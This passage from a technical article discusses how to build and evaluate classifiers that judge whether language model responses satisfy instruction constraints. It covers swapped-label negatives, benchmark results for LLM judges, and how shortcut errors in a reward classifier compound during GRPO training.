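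Wang and colleagues used each response to an altered instruction only as a negative example. They could also have paired it with the altered instruction as a positive example, so that the same text appeared with both labels.

#### Search results that swap labels

*Promptriever* changes the requirement by adding an instruction to a search query. Its training data improved p-MRR, which measures how a ranking responds to a changed instruction on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means the ranking didn't change. A search model trained without instructions scored −3.1. Adding instructions to the training queries raised this to 5.7, and adding passages that broke the instructions raised it to 8.8.

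But GPT-4o wrote those failing passages, while most of the passages that satisfied the instructions came from the web, so the model could have learned to rank GPT-4o's style lower. Weller and colleagues didn't test for this.

In *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise these negatives as "fixed failures" because each passage appears only as something to reject. For each pair of passages, they had a language model write a second instruction that made the good passage bad and the bad passage good. One annotator checked 100 of the new instructions and found more than 99% usable. The swap should also weaken any cue from GPT-4o's style, because the passages it wrote now appear as both good and bad examples.

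They then compared training sets of equal size on a search model with 305 million parameters:

| Training examples | Sensitivity to instructions (p-MRR) | Overall retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 original | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| 240,000 original, 240,000 swapped | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| 440,000 original, 440,000 without instructions | 5.3 | 20.9 |
| 440,000 original, 440,000 swapped | 8.3 | 21.4 |

Swapped examples made the model more sensitive to instructions in both comparisons, but lowered the overall score in the smaller one. Zeng and colleagues suggest the score fell because swapped examples reuse the same queries and passages, so the model trains on fewer distinct ones. A second search model showed the same pattern. For a classifier, too, it may work best to add examples with changed requirements to a varied set of responses rather than replace part of the set with them.

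### Choosing a method for each constraint

No single method suits all four constraints in the water notice:

| Constraint | Main source of negatives | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| c1: at most 60 words | The same notices with a lower limit | Notices with an extra sentence |
| c2: include 555-0142 | Omission | Edits that change one digit |
| c3: no "unfortunately" | Insertion of the word | The same notices with the ban reversed |
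| c4: friendly tone | Notices written to a different tone | Small edits, and natural failures labelled by people |

For c1, changing the limit takes no extra work and produces violations of any size, including notices that are one word too long. Omitting the constraint would produce few violations, since most notices of this kind have fewer than 60 words anyway.

Omission works well for c2, but a classifier trained only on notices without a number might accept any phone number. The one-digit edits teach it to check the exact digits.

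Omitting c3 produces too few responses that actually violate it, and inserting violations avoids this shortage. Code can check c3 and the two constraints before it, so training a response-level classifier on them is mainly useful for teaching it to judge similar constraints that code can't check.

c4 is the most difficult case, because openly rude notices are poor substitutes for natural failures. Asking for "an official, impersonal tone" should give more realistic failures. If 10% of those notices still came across as friendly, 1,000 of them would include 900 real failures, compared with 200 from omitting the constraint. A judge would still have to check them, and small edits could supply the borderline cases.

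### Test the classifier on failures that nobody planned

A test set made in the same way as the training data will contain the same shortcuts, so the most informative test uses natural failures, preferably from models and tasks that were not used to make the training set. A developer should also keep all versions of a response on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the classifier could be trained on one version and tested on an edited copy of it.

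*MCJudgeBench*, from May 2026, provides a small test of this kind. Qwen3-4B-Instruct responded to 141 instructions containing a total of 653 constraints. The researchers chose a small model because stronger ones would have made too few mistakes. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88.

The benchmark reports both accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In the table below, the first row is a simple calculation from the label counts, and the last column gives the share of verdicts that changed after a harmless rewording or rearrangement of the response:

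| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.60 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.64 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 7.3% |

Accuracy is almost useless here because 555 of the 653 labels are "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1, yet it was less accurate than a judge that always answers "yes" would be. All the judges did worst on "partial" cases, which they often labelled "yes". None of these models is the latest from its developer, but accuracy will be just as misleading for any classifier tested on data where most responses comply.

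The last column tests for the oversensitivity that edited captions caused in image models. A classifier trained only on harmful edits might change its verdict much more often than these judges did.

Only 65 of the labels are "no", so the benchmark can't separate classifiers of similar quality. If a classifier caught 80% of those failures, its true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 250 failures, and at the same failure rate, people would have to judge about 2,500 constraints to find them.

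Earlier benchmarks gave only an overall verdict, which doesn't show which constraint a judge got wrong. LLMBar, from 2024, tested which of two responses a judge preferred. According to the summary in *MCJudgeBench*, it showed that a more polished style can mislead judges into choosing the response that follows the instruction less well.

Some tests need no new responses. A developer can train a second classifier on the same data with the constraints removed. If it still separates positives from negatives, the responses contain a shortcut, or the training constraints are so alike that the classifier can infer them. Training another classifier on the constraints alone shows whether their wording predicts the label. The developer can also keep each test response and reverse its constraint to see whether the original classifier's verdict changes.

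### Which errors matter in a reward

When a classifier supplies a reward, accepting a failing response is usually worse than rejecting a good one. Whether the mistakes follow a pattern also matters. In *Precision over Diversity*, random false rewards did no harm at rates up to 10%. Zeng and colleagues suggest this was because the false rewards left most rankings within a group of responses intact, and may have encouraged the model to try new approaches.

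A shortcut causes systematic errors. Suppose a model writes ten curt notices, two of them with exclamation marks, and the classifier accepts only those two as friendly. They get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Under GRPO, the two notices get an advantage of +2 and the rest get −0.5. The next group will contain more exclamation marks, and the classifier will accept more of the notices. If the classifier had accepted two curt notices at random, no feature would be rewarded consistently, and the errors would tend to cancel out over many groups.

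The 10% figure is therefore not a safe error rate for a trained classifier. A shortcut that affects 2% of responses at the start of training could affect most of them by the end.

Zeng and colleagues also trained on a mixture of hard and soft constraints. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6% on five benchmarks before training, 57.9% after training on hard constraints alone, and 55.2% after training on soft constraints alone, with Qwen-3-32B as the judge. Training on the mixture gave 57.3%, although hard constraints made up only about a fifth of it. The mixture did best on CFBench, which includes soft constraints, so soft constraints can still help despite an unreliable judge.

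They then removed the constraints that the model never satisfied and allowed at most one soft constraint per prompt. The average rose to 64.8%. The judge's recall had been 5.6 percentage points lower when a prompt had two soft constraints instead of one. A response-level classifier avoids this problem because it judges each constraint separately.

Precision, the share of accepted responses that really comply, can be high even when the classifier is weak. A classifier that accepts every compliant response and catches half of the failures has 89% precision if 80% of responses comply. On a harder prompt where only 20% comply, the same classifier has 33% precision. The share of failures the classifier catches is a more stable measure, and a developer should report it for each type of constraint.

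Even that figure can become outdated during training, as the model moves towards responses that the classifier scores highly. A quick way to anticipate this is to sample many responses to each prompt and have people check the one with the highest score. If these top-scoring responses fail more often as the number of samples grows, the classifier is rewarding something other than compliance.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test, using GPT-4 to compare the responses that different reward models chose. With 4 samples per prompt, Crome's choice beat the standard model's 28% of the time and lost 14%. With 32 samples, it won 45% and lost 22%, so its lead grew from 14 to 23 percentage points.

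### The missing experiment

A direct comparison of edited and omission negatives would have to keep everything else the same. It could work like this:

1. One model writes responses to 20,000 prompts with several constraints each. A checker confirms that they comply, and they serve as the positives for every classifier.
2. For each prompt, the researchers choose one constraint. The same model edits the response to break it, and separately writes a new response without having received it.
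3. The researchers train three classifiers from the same starting model. The first gets 20,000 edited negatives, the second gets 20,000 omission negatives, and the third gets 10,000 of each, with every prompt used once.
4. They test each classifier on new edited negatives, new omission negatives, a mixture of the two, and natural failures from several other models. Each test set also needs compliant responses, to measure false alarms.

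People or programs should label all the test responses, because labels assigned by how each response was made would reward a classifier for detecting the method used. The natural failures matter most, and 1,000 of them would be enough to measure the difference between two classifiers' detection rates to within about 3 percentage points, if the classifiers disagree on a fifth of them.

Step 3 should be run twice, once with the automatic labels and once after a checker has removed the mislabeled negatives and new ones have been added to keep the sets the same size. If the classifier trained on omission negatives improved greatly after the check, accidental compliance was its main problem. If the classifier trained on edits caught nearly all new edits but missed many natural failures, it had probably learned a shortcut or too narrow a range of violations. Repeating the experiment with harmless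 edits among the positives would help tell these two explanations apart.

The researchers should report results separately for each type of constraint, since an average could hide opposite results for c2 and c3. They should also train each classifier several times with different random seeds, and repeat the whole comparison with a second generator in case the better method depends on the model that writes the responses. The last step would be to train models using each classifier as a reward and have people check those models' responses.
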